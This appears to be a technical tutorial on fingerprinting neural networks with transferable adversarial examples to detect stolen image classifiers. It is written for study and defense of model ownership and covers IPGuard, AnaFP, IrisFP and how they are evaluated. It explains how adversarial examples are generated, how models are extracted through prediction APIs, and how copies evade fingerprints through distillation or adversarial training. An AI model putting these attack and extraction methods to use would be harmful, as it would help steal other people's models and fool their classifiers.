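# Fingerprinting Neural Networks with Transferable Adversarial Examples

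## Model theft, fingerprints and adversarial examples

A model fingerprint is a set of test inputs together with one trained neural network's answers to them. The network's owner uses it to find out whether another network is a copy, by sending the inputs to that network and counting how often the answers agree. Two accurate networks agree on most everyday inputs even if neither was copied from the other, so agreement on those inputs is weak evidence of copying. Many fingerprints therefore use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a particular network gets them wrong. A copy tends to make the same mistakes as the original, while a network trained independently tends to make different ones.

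Owners want such a test because training a good network takes data, computing power and expertise, and copying one takes much less. A match is not conclusive on its own. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), which introduced an early fingerprinting method for image classifiers, treats a match as grounds for further steps, such as collecting other evidence and filing a lawsuit.

### A classifier and its mistakes

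CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cat, dog, automobile and truck. Most experiments on fingerprints use it or a similar collection. For each photograph, a network that sorts them into these classes computes ten numbers, called logits, one per class. The softmax formula turns the logits into confidence scores that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the label. If the logit for cat is 6.0, the logit for dog is 4.5 and every other logit is below 1, the label is "cat", with a confidence of about 0.8, compared with about 0.18 for dog.

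The gap between the two highest logits, here 1.5, is the logit margin. Changing the photograph bit by bit can shrink the margin until the two classes tie. The network's decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie, and it divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one label. Separately trained networks have different decision boundaries even when they learned from the same photographs. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) relies on this difference, as do many earlier methods.

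An adversarial example is an image that someone has moved across the boundary with a change too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and reported that many such images also fool networks other than the one they were made from, which is now called transferability. An untargeted adversarial example can produce any wrong label, while a targeted one has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "truck" for an image of a cat.

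The usual way to make one borrows the machinery of training. Training computes how the loss, a measure of the network's error, changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), does this in one step, moving every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps. In its untargeted and targeted versions it reads

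$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x' = x - \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $L$ the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $t$ the label the attacker wants. The plus sign increases the error on the correct label; the minus sign reduces the error on the wanted one. Crude as it is, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

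Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back to within $\epsilon$ of the original. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that alters the label. This search takes far longer and leaves the image close to the decision boundary, whereas FGSM may move it well past the boundary.

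### Two routes to a stolen model

A thief can take the weights themselves. An insider may sell them, or an intruder may break into the machine that stores them. The thief then usually alters the network, either to suit a new purpose or to hide where it came from. Fine-tuning trains the network a little further on other data, pruning removes the weights that matter least, and quantization stores weights at lower precision. All three start from the owner's weights, so they shift the decision boundary but rarely change it completely.

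In model extraction, an attacker copies a model without access to its weights by sending inputs to the owner's application programming interface (API), recording the answers, and building a new model that reproduces them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this on logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. For an input $x$ with $d$ features, the model returns the confidence score $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$. The logarithm of the odds is then $w\cdot x+\beta$, which is linear in the unknown weights $w$ and $\beta$, so $d+1$ random queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. The attack needed 650 queries and 70 seconds against a model of handwritten digits that the researchers had placed on Amazon's service themselves. When a service returned only labels, without confidence scores, attacks needed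 up to 100 times more queries, but for several types of model the copies still matched the original on more than 99% of inputs.

Attackers usually copy a large neural network by training a new network on the original's recorded answers, a technique known as distillation, rather than by solving for its weights. The new network shares no weights with the original and may have a different architecture. An extracted copy is much harder to recognise than a fine-tuned one because it inherits from the original only through those answers.

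Developers often use distillation legitimately, to make smaller versions of their own models, but they complain when others use it to copy those models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its language model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on such campaigns and named six Chinese companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that, by October, new countermeasures had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. These campaigns used one model's answers to train another that also learned from much other data, so the result is at most a partial copy. The fingerprinting experiments mostly deal with a simpler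 case, in which a classifier learns one task from one source.

The *source model* is the model whose owner wants to recognise copies of it. The *suspect model* is the model under test. It is either a *derived model*, made from the source model by changing its weights or by training on its outputs, or an *independent model*, trained for the same task without using the source model.

The papers use other terms, and two of them, "surrogate" and "reference", change meaning from paper to paper, so a reader who assumes a fixed meaning for either will misread the results. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019), a "surrogate" is a stolen copy and a "reference model" is an independent one. Yang and colleagues use "surrogate" for the models that an owner trains locally for practice, both imitation copies and independent models.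 *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the same two collections "reference" sets. *Stand-in model* is a safer name for any model that someone trains locally to imitate others that they cannot inspect.

### Generate and Verify

Lukas and colleagues define fingerprinting as two procedures. *Generate* takes the source model and its training data and produces a secret set of inputs, along with the source model's label for each. *Verify* compares the suspect model's labels for those inputs with the stored ones and returns 1 for "derived" or 0 for "independent". The inputs have to stay secret because a thief who knew them could train the copy to label them differently.

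The comparison is a simple count. With $N$ inputs $x_i$, stored labels $y_i$ and a suspect model $S$, the matching rate is

$$\alpha_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[S(x_i) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the labels agree and 0 if they do not. Verify returns 1 when $\alpha_S$ reaches a threshold $\theta$ that the owner has fixed beforehand.

Suppose the owner of the ten-class photograph classifier has prepared 100 adversarial images, such as altered cats that the source model classifies as dogs and altered automobiles that it classifies as trucks. The suspect model gives the same label as the source model on 85 of them. Its matching rate of 85% is above the 63% threshold, so Verify returns 1.

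In an experiment by Lukas and colleagues that allowed only a very small change to each image ($\epsilon = 0.01$), derived models matched the source model on 85% of the inputs on average, and independent models on 42%. Random guessing among ten classes would match on 10%, so independent models shared far more of the source model's mistakes than chance would produce. Lukas and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network that misclassifies an altered cat is likely to label it a dog, whoever trained it, and because networks trained on the same data tend to have the same weaknesses. The threshold therefore has to separate copies from independent models of the same task, since a score well above chance is not in itself a sign of theft.

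A threshold also doesn't carry over from one fingerprint to another. When the same researchers allowed larger changes ($\epsilon = 0.15$), derived models matched on 98% of inputs and independent ones on 75%. The threshold rose to 87%, so a suspect model with 85 matches out of 100 would not have been flagged as derived.

### Who has access to what

White-box access to a model means having its weights and being able to compute gradients through it, while black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. The owner usually has white-box access to the source model, so Generate can use gradient methods such as PGD. Verify needs only black-box access to the suspect model, which is what the owner usually has. An outside auditor may have only black-box access to both models.

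*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of existing methods, distinguishes black-box services that return a single label, the few most likely labels, or the full scores. Two models that both answer "dog" look identical through a label-only API, though one may be nearly certain and the other close to a tie. Cao and colleagues use only labels so that their test works on any service. Owners can hide the scores to make extraction harder, but thieves can also hide them to leave the owner with less to compare.

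In the setting of Lukas and colleagues, the owner also does not know the suspect model's architecture, what data the thief used or how the model was stolen, and can make only a limited number of queries. The thief may have the source model's weights, unlimited computing power and plenty of suitable photographs, but lacks enough correct labels for those photographs. Anyone with enough labels could train a model honestly and would have no need to steal one. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, because a fingerprint that survives such a thief should also survive a weaker one.

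### How a watermark differs

The older way to mark a network is to add a watermark during training or fine-tuning. Some watermarks are messages written into the weights, which the owner can read only with white-box access to the suspect model. For others, the owner adds odd images with labels of their choice to the training data, so that the network memorizes those labels. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the images and compares labels, as with a fingerprint. A fingerprint doesn't require this extra training, because the owner searches for unusual answers that the network already gives.

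Fingerprinting therefore does not reduce accuracy, and it works on networks that nobody can retrain. Cao and colleagues point to a watermarking scheme that lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by 0.5% after embedding only 20 images. That loss is significant, because a celebrated redesign of one network architecture had gained only about 1% on the same task. Some watermarks also fail against extraction, including at least two label-based schemes that Lukas and colleagues cite.

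Watermarks still have one advantage over fingerprints. An owner who assigned the odd labels at random can calculate how often an unrelated network would match them by luck. Nobody can do that for mistakes found in a finished network, so fingerprinting's reliability has to be established by experiment. Godinot and colleagues warn that fingerprinting offers no theoretical guarantee on its rate of false alarms.

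Work on language models also blurs the distinction between fingerprints and watermarks. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "intrinsic" fingerprints, which come from the unmodified model, from "invasive" ones, which are embedded by modifying the model and are therefore watermarks.

### Measuring whether a fingerprint works

A fingerprint's *robustness* is its ability to recognise derived models after the thief has changed them, and its *uniqueness* is its ability to avoid flagging independent models. Researchers measure both by running Verify on a collection of each kind of model. Yang and colleagues, for instance, tested their method on 120 derived and 120 independent models, none of which they had used to make the fingerprint.

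Each threshold gives a true positive rate, which is the share of derived models that the test flags, and a false positive rate, which is the share of independent models that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the two rates against each other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is a common summary, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen derived model has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the test does no better than chance.

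An average over different kinds of theft can hide a method's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues report an overall AUC of 0.957 on the ten-class photographs. The AUC was 1.000 against pruned copies and 0.979 against fine-tuned ones, but it fell to 0.756 against copies made by distillation, which was still better than any of the six rival methods they tried.

The AUC also gives weight to thresholds that no owner could use, because too many independent models would be flagged as copies. Godinot and colleagues therefore report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of no more than 5%. With 120 independent models, that allows up to six wrongful accusations. Geng and colleagues measure robustness similarly, at several false positive rates. To measure uniqueness, they fix the share of copies that the test may miss and count how many independent models it correctly clears.

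Godinot and colleagues applied the stricter measure with 100 queries and a 5% false positive rate. IPGuard, which picks its inputs near the decision boundary, caught every fine-tuned copy and 94% of pruned ones, but only 64% of copies trained on the source model's scores and 12% of those trained on its labels alone. Flagging models at random would have caught 5% of the copies.

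## Choosing test inputs by their distance from the decision boundary

IPGuard and many later methods choose test inputs close to the source model's decision boundary. The argument for this is that independently trained networks have different boundaries, a derived model keeps much of its source's boundary, and a few inputs are enough to show whose boundary a suspect model has. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that IPGuard depends on the assumption that the source model's boundary is closer to those of its modified copies than to those of other classifiers.

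### How boundaries differ and what copies inherit

Yang and colleagues cite *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* for the first premise, but in that paper Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) found only partial support for it. They picked three photographs at random from CIFAR-10 and had two networks label 2,500 blends of the three, all of which lie on a plane in the space of possible images. They repeated this for 500 sets of three photographs and counted how often the two networks' labels agreed.

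Two ResNet-18 networks (a common design for image classifiers), trained on the same data from different random starting weights, agreed on 83.7% of the points. Two small vision transformers, a newer design, agreed on 75.1%. Agreement between ResNet-18 networks ranged from 79.8% to 87.2%, depending on the algorithm that adjusted the weights. Very wide networks agreed more than narrower ones of the same type. Boundaries differed more between families of architecture. The convolutional networks ResNet, DenseNet and VGG had similar boundaries, while transformers and fully connected networks differed from these and from each other.

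An independent model with an unrelated architecture should therefore be fairly easy to tell from a copy. It is harder to tell a copy from a model that a competitor trained without copying, using the same architecture and the same public photographs.

Two such networks agree on 84% of points. On ordinary test photographs they agree even more often, at 96% for ResNet-18, according to the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*. These figures are averages over many inputs, most of which probably lie well inside a region that both networks label the same way. A fingerprint can instead use inputs right beside one network's boundary, which are the most likely to fall on the other side of a slightly different boundary. Cao and colleagues trained 50 networks with the source model's architecture from different starting weights, and none gave the source model's label on more than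 9% of the inputs that IPGuard had chosen. The match rate can fall below that of random guessing because an independent network tends to give an altered cat image its original label, "cat", which counts as a mismatch.

How much of the boundary a copy inherits depends on how the thief made it. The IPGuard experiments below show that most of it survives fine-tuning and pruning. For distillation, Somepalli and colleagues compared each distilled network with one that had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only in learning from the true labels. In almost every pairing, the distilled network's boundary was closer to the teacher's. It could still be too far away for a fingerprint to work, because a fingerprint needs the copy's boundary to fall on the right side of particular points.

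The remaining premise, that a few points are enough, holds only if the points are chosen carefully. Images made of random pixels are nearly useless. Somepalli and colleagues prove that a network whose output varies smoothly gives almost the same output over most of the space of possible images. In their illustrations, one DenseNet labelled every random-pixel image "bird". Such images reveal a network's default answer but little about its decision boundary, whose detailed structure lies near real photographs.

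### How IPGuard finds its inputs

Points on the boundary itself take up a negligible share of the space of images, so nobody will find one by sampling at random. IPGuard searches for nearby points with gradient descent instead. The search starts from an image that the source model labels $i$, takes some other class $j$ as its target, and changes the pixels to minimise

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x)-Z_j(x)+k\big)\;+\;\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\max_{t\neq i,j} Z_t(x)-Z_i(x)\Big),$$

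where $Z_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ equals $s$ if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The left-hand term reaches zero when the target class leads the original class by at least $k$. The right-hand term is zero when no other class scores above the original one. When both are zero, the source model gives the image the target label, with the original label in second place and a logit margin of at least $k$.

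The photograph from the previous section has a logit of 6.0 for cat, 4.5 for dog and less than 1 for every other class. If the target is dog and $k=2$, the left-hand term is $6.0-4.5+2=3.5$, and the right-hand term is 0 because no third class has a higher logit than cat. The search then changes the pixels until, for example, the logit is 6.4 for dog and 4.4 for cat. Both terms are now 0, so the search stops, and the source model classifies the image as a dog by a margin of 2. If the logit for truck had risen above cat's, the right-hand term would have become positive, and the search would have moved the image back towards the decision boundary between cat and dog.

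The search stops as soon as the sum reaches zero, so the final margin is usually close to $k$. This means $k$ controls how far past the boundary the image ends up. Cao and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps, but most images needed only a few.

The owner also has to choose a starting image and a target class. Cao and colleagues tried starting from training photographs and from random pixels. For the target, they tried a random class and the "least-likely" class, the one with the lowest logit for the starting image. Training photographs with least-likely targets gave the best results. Cao and colleagues suspect that the boundary with the least-likely class is more distinctive. Two networks may well both misclassify some cats as dogs, but they are less likely to have the same boundary between cats and the class that seems least like a cat.

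### The experiments and the ARUC measure

Cao and colleagues fingerprinted three source models, one each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). Each fingerprint had 100 inputs, and raising the number to 10,000 brought a negligible improvement.

They made the derived models by fine-tuning or retraining the last layer or all layers of each source model, or by pruning single weights or whole filters, which are groups of weights that respond to one visual pattern. They increased the pruning until accuracy fell by more than 3 percentage points, assuming a thief would stop there. This gave 15 derived models for CIFAR-10, 14 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet. They compared these with 80 independent models each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including 50 with the source model's architecture, and 10 for ImageNet. None of the independent ImageNet models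 had the source model's architecture, because training one would have taken too much computation, so ImageNet was an easier test of uniqueness.

On CIFAR-10, every fine-tuned or retrained copy matched the source model on all 100 inputs. Filter pruning lowered the match rate most, but even the most heavily pruned copy, which had lost seven-sixteenths of the filters in the affected layers, matched on 71%. Independent models matched on at most 9%, so any threshold between 9% and 71% would have classified every model correctly. The corresponding range was 2% to 99% on CIFAR-100 and 1% to 90% on ImageNet.

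AUC does not reflect the size of such gaps, since it equals 1 however narrow they are. Cao and colleagues therefore introduced another measure, the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves (ARUC). For a threshold $\theta$, let $R(\theta)$ be the share of derived models that the test flags and $U(\theta)$ the share of independent models that it leaves unflagged. Then

$$\mathrm{ARUC}=\int_0^1 \min\{R(\theta),\,U(\theta)\}\,d\theta .$$

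Suppose every derived model matched on 52% of inputs and every independent model on 50%. AUC would be a perfect 1, but only thresholds between 50% and 52% would separate the two groups, so ARUC would be 0.02. With rates of 95% and 5%, ARUC would be 0.90. A wide gap helps because an owner has to fix the threshold before seeing the suspect model, which may be unlike any model in the experiment.

Cao and colleagues compared IPGuard with random images and with three ways of making adversarial examples: FGSM, its iterative version IGSM, and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

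| Method | ARUC, CIFAR-10 | ARUC, CIFAR-100 | ARUC, ImageNet | Time for 100 ImageNet inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.22 | under 1 second |
| FGSM | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 12 seconds |
| IGSM | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 48 seconds |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 34 hours |
| IPGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.1 hours |

IPGuard separated the models about as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10 it took 38 seconds, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than five and a half hours. IPGuard is faster because it doesn't look for the smallest possible change to an input, and its changes were about twice as large on CIFAR-100. Speed matters to an owner who retrains a model often and needs a new fingerprint each time.

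### Why neither near nor far points are ideal

Moving a test input farther from the source model's decision boundary makes it more robust but less unique. Very close to the boundary, the input's two leading logits are almost equal, so even a slight difference in another network's boundary can change the label. This helps distinguish independent models from the source, but it also means that a stolen copy may no longer match after fine-tuning. Far beyond the boundary, modifying the source model rarely changes the label, but the image may have acquired so many features of the new class that independent models give it the same label too.

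The weaker methods in the comparison err in opposite directions. IGSM stops as soon as the label changes, so its images are barely across the boundary. On CIFAR-10, no independent model matched on more than 3% of them, but the most heavily pruned copy matched on only 9%, compared with 71% of IPGuard's images. FGSM often puts its images too far past the boundary. Its matching rate was 74% for one pruned copy and as high as 78% for an independent network, so no threshold could have classified both correctly.

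IPGuard can be tuned between these extremes through $k$. When Cao and colleagues increased $k$, matching rates rose for both derived and independent models. They rose faster for derived models at first and for independent models later, so ARUC rose and then fell. On ImageNet, ARUC had not begun to fall even at $k=200$. No single value of $k$ suits every network, and the only way to find a good one is to try several.

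The published scores are somewhat optimistic because Cao and colleagues set each method's parameter to whatever value gave the best ARUC on the models in the test, whereas an owner would have to set it without access to the suspect model. They did not test model extraction, for lack of resources. They did name distillation as a possible way for a thief to evade the method, and it later proved to be one.

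Even against fine-tuning, IPGuard's results depend on how much the thief fine-tunes. Cao and colleagues found perfect matching after fine-tuning, but when Yang and colleagues ran IPGuard on their own CIFAR-10 models, its AUC was 0.999 for pruned copies and only 0.741 for fine-tuned ones. The likely reason is that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes through the data, long enough to move the boundary substantially. A claim that a fingerprint survives fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the amount of fine-tuning.

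### Calculating the right distance

Yang and colleagues wanted to replace this trial and error with a calculation. Their method, AnaFP, starts from anchors, which are training photographs that the source model labels correctly by a large logit margin. For each anchor, the Carlini-Wagner attack finds the smallest change $\delta$ that brings it to the decision boundary. AnaFP then goes further in the same direction, making the test input the anchor plus $\tau\delta$, where the stretch factor $\tau$ is greater than 1. A stretch factor of 2 would place the input as far beyond the boundary as the anchor is in front of it.

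Robustness sets the lower limit on $\tau$. Suppose that modifying the source model shifts each logit at the test input by at most $\varepsilon$ (a different quantity from the pixel change $\epsilon$ in FGSM). In the worst case, the new label's logit falls by $\varepsilon$ and the original label's rises by $\varepsilon$, so the new label's lead shrinks by $2\varepsilon$. The new label's logit will still be higher in the modified copy if its lead in the source model was more than $2\varepsilon$.

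The lead is zero at the boundary and grows beyond it. If $c$ is the rate at which it grows there, given by the length of the gradient, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the distance from the anchor to the boundary, the lead at the test input is approximately $c(\tau-1)\lVert\delta\rVert$. Requiring this to exceed $2\varepsilon$ gives

$$\tau > 1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{c\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

The upper limit comes from uniqueness. Suppose that every independent model labels the anchor correctly by a margin of at least $m$, and that none of its logits changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance between the anchor and the test input. Moving the image a distance of $\tau\lVert\delta\rVert$ can then lower the correct label's logit by at most $L\tau\lVert\delta\rVert$ and raise a rival's by the same amount. An independent model will keep the anchor's original label, and so fail to match, as long as $m$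 is greater than $2L\tau\lVert\delta\rVert$. Together the two conditions give the interval

$$1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{c\lVert\delta\rVert} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m}{2L\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

Suppose an anchor lies at distance $\lVert\delta\rVert=0.5$ from the boundary, with $c=8$, $m=6$ and $L=1.5$. If copies shift the logits by at most $\varepsilon=0.5$, the stretch factor has a lower limit of $1+1/4=1.25$ and an upper limit of $6/1.5=4$. A factor of 2.6, near the middle, puts the input 0.8 beyond the boundary. There the new label leads by about 6.4 in the source model, and a copy can reduce that lead by at most 1. An independent model's margin for the original label, which was at least 6 at the anchor, is still at least 2.1.

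Suppose copies shift the logits by as much as $\varepsilon=7$. The lower limit rises to $1+14/4=4.5$, which is above the upper limit of 4, so no stretch factor satisfies both conditions. Any point far enough past the boundary to keep its label after the thief's changes is also so far that an independent model might give it the same label. AnaFP discards such an anchor.

Multiplying the interval by $\lVert\delta\rVert$ gives the allowed range for the test input's distance from the anchor, which must be greater than $\lVert\delta\rVert+2\varepsilon/c$ and less than $m/(2L)$. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the distance must be between 0.625 and 2. Good anchors are therefore photographs that lie close to the source model's boundary but that independent models classify with a large margin. The CIFAR-10 experiments reflect this reliance on large margins. Anchors with a source-model margin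 below 2.5 produced no usable fingerprints, those between 2.5 and 5 produced three, and those above 5 produced 57.

### From the formula to a working fingerprint

Yang and colleagues state the interval as a guarantee, but two steps in the derivation weaken it. The formula for the lower limit assumes that the new label's lead changes linearly beyond the boundary. This is reasonable over a short distance, but in the example above $\tau$ could be as high as 4, which is three times as far past the boundary as the anchor is in front of it. A network's logits can level off or change direction over that distance, and the derivation doesn't account for the resulting error. It also compares the new label only with the original one, so the copy could still predict a third class.

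The quantities $m$, $L$ and $\varepsilon$ are also bounds over every possible independent or derived model. Nobody can examine all of these, so Yang and colleagues estimate the bounds from stand-ins: six derived models, made by fine-tuning and distillation, and six independent models, covering two architectures. To estimate $L$, they measure how much each independent stand-in's logits change between the anchor and the boundary point, although the test input lies further out, where the change per unit of distance may be greater. The shift $\varepsilon$ depends on the position of the test input, which depends on $\tau$, so AnaFP tries 500 values of $\tau$ and keeps the one with the most room on both sides.

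The biggest concession is the use of less cautious estimates. With estimates close to the worst case among the stand-ins, AnaFP produced no valid fingerprints for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirements by using the median of $m$ and of $L$, which gave 56 fingerprints and an AUC of 0.957. Relaxing the requirements much further gave 1,158 fingerprints, but many were poor and the AUC fell to 0.896.

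When medians are used, for a typical anchor, about half of the independent stand-ins have a smaller margin than the formula assumes, and about half have logits that change faster, so the guarantee no longer applies to fingerprints chosen this way. The interval is used to filter out unpromising anchors and pick a sensible distance for the rest, and the evidence supporting it is experimental.

AnaFP performed well against most kinds of modification. Its overall AUC was 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.893 on CIFAR-100, 0.963 on handwritten digits and 0.926 on a collection of protein structures. The best of the six rival methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which uses chains of inputs that cross several boundaries, scored 0.878 and 0.850. AnaFP's advantage was largest for copies that the thief had trained further on adversarial examples, which is a direct attack on this kind of fingerprint. Its AUC for these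 copies on CIFAR-10 was 0.983, and no rival exceeded 0.783. Choosing a separate distance for each anchor also worked better than giving every input the same lead in confidence. AnaFP took 33 minutes to fingerprint a ResNet-18, compared with about one minute for IPGuard.

Distilled copies remained hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that caught 80% of them also flagged 22% of independent models, far too many false positives for an owner to accuse someone of copying. On CIFAR-100, the AUC against distillation was 0.596, little better than chance.

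These figures also indicate that the lower limit on $\tau$ did not hold for new distilled copies. If it had, those copies would have kept nearly all the source model's labels and been as easy to recognise as pruned ones. Yang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$, without relaxing it, to the largest shift among the derived stand-ins, which included distilled models. Either six stand-ins were too few to show how far distillation can shift the logits, or the straight-line approximation failed at the distances involved.

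### Points where many classes meet

IPGuard and AnaFP both place each input near the border between two classes. IrisFP, by Geng and colleagues, instead starts from points where the network scores all the classes almost equally. Other researchers had already used such points to detect tampering, because even slight changes to a network alter its answers there. A fingerprint has to survive changes, so IrisFP moves each input slightly away from that point and into one class.

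IrisFP specifies the confidence scores that the source model should give each test input. With $C$ classes, a randomly chosen target class receives $1/C+b$, where $b$ is a small bonus, and the other classes share the rest equally. For CIFAR-10, $b$ is 0.2, so the target class receives 0.30 and each of the other nine about 0.08. Gradient descent changes a photograph until the source model's scores are close to these values, with a penalty that keeps the change small.

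Geng and colleagues argue that this position gives the winning class a bigger lead without moving the image deep into that class's region. The CIFAR-10 scores give this some support. A score of 0.30 against 0.08 corresponds to a logit margin of about 1.35. With only two classes in contention, the same gap in confidence would mean scores of 0.61 and 0.39 and a logit margin of about 0.45, which a thief's changes could reverse more easily. However, at this position nine rivals might overtake the winner, instead of one. Geng and colleagues offer a diagram and experiments for their claim, but no proof.

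IrisFP next makes several slightly altered versions of each image, each with a random target class. Each fingerprint is then a group of five similar images that the source model labels in a particular pattern. An independent model might match one of the five labels by luck but is unlikely to match most of them.

The last step uses stand-ins to discard weak groups. Geng and colleagues trained nine derived and nine independent models and measured how many images in each group every model matched. They rank the groups by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of how well two sets of scores separate:

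$$d=\frac{\mu_D-\mu_I}{\sqrt{(\sigma_D^2+\sigma_I^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_I$ are the average matching rates of the derived and independent stand-ins and $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_I$ are the standard deviations. The 40 best groups form the fingerprint, which takes 200 queries to check.

Each group has its own threshold, an average of $\mu_D$ and $\mu_I$ that gives more weight to the less scattered set. If derived stand-ins match on an average of 80% of a group's images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and independent ones on 20%, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is $(0.8/0.1+0.2/0.2)/(1/0.1+1/0.2)=0.6$. A suspect model has to match on three of the five images for the group to count. The owner flags the suspect model if enough groups count, and requiring a little under half of the groups worked best.

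Geng and colleagues tested IrisFP on five image datasets and three architectures, with 120 derived and 120 independent models in each setting. Its AUC ranged from 0.854 to 0.963 and was higher than that of all four rival methods in every setting. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.893. They did not compare IrisFP with AnaFP, which scored 0.957 on the same architecture and data in a separate experiment. The two scores are not directly comparable because the test models differed, and those of Geng and colleagues seem to have been harder to tell apart. The method based on chains of inputs scored 0.799 on their models and 0.878 on those used to test AnaFP.

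IrisFP did better against distillation than AnaFP had on CIFAR-100, with an AUC of 0.927, though here too the test models differed. IrisFP's main weakness was adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, its AUC against adversarially trained copies was 0.545. IPGuard's was 0.316, which means these copies usually matched the source model less often than independent models did.

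Geng and colleagues also measured what each part of the method contributes. On CIFAR-10, single images near the meeting point of the classes, with no further processing, had an AUC of 0.691, barely above the 0.675 that IPGuard achieved on the same models with points near a single border. Using the stand-in models to select the best images raised the AUC to 0.748, using selected groups of five raised it to 0.812, and giving each group its own threshold raised it to 0.893. Most of the improvement over IPGuard therefore came from grouping the inputs and testing them on stand-in models, and little came from the new location. Adding stand-ins also raised the AUC, on CIFAR-100 from 0.792 with one model of each kind to 0.918 with twelve.

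## What transferability is and why it occurs

IPGuard, AnaFP and IrisFP all control where an input lies relative to the source model's decision boundary. A fingerprint also depends on how other networks classify that input, and therefore on transferability. Most research on transferability concerns attackers who make an adversarial example on their own model and use it to try to fool another model that they cannot inspect. In this section, the source model is the model used to make the example.

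### Transfer as a probability

How well an adversarial example transfers depends on which networks one has in mind. Let $\mathcal F$ be a set of models, $x'$ the altered image, $y$ its correct label and $t$ one particular wrong label. For a model $f$ drawn at random from $\mathcal F$, the probabilities of untargeted and targeted transfer are

$$T(x')=\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal F}\big[f(x')\neq y\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad T_t(x')=\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal F}\big[f(x')=t\big].$$

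Suppose the source model labels an altered image of a cat "dog". Of ten other networks, four label it "cat", three "dog", two "frog" and one "deer". The estimate of $T$ is 0.6, and the estimate of $T_t$ for "dog" is 0.3.

A fingerprint needs targeted transfer because only the source model's own label counts as a match. The networks that output "frog" and "deer" are therefore mismatches, just like those that output "cat". If the owner uses an untargeted attack and it happens to produce "dog", then "dog" becomes the stored label and the only one that counts. Averaged over all test inputs, $T_t$ is the expected matching rate of a model from $\mathcal F$. The owner wants $T_t$ to be high over derived models and low over independent ones, a combination that Lukas and colleagues call conferrability.

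Attackers usually accept any wrong label, so most published transfer rates are estimates of $T$ over independent models. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. A high rate can mislead, because it may reflect the size of the change to the image rather than any similarity between the two models. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, point out that a source model that is hard to fool requires large changes, and large changes will fool almost any weaker model.

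### Two linear classifiers

Transfer is simplest to calculate for two linear models that separate two classes. Each model computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant and chooses the class by the sign of the result. Let $w$ be the source model's weight vector and $v$ the other model's, both scaled to length 1, so that the absolute value of each result is the image's distance from that model's boundary. The other model classifies an image $x$ correctly with margin $m = v\cdot x+b$, where $b$ is its constant.

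The most efficient way to fool the source model is to move the image straight towards its boundary, against $w$. After a step of length $d$, the other model's margin is

$$v\cdot(x-d\,w)+b \;=\; m-d\,(v\cdot w)\;=\;m-d\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The margin reaches zero at $d=m/\cos\theta$.

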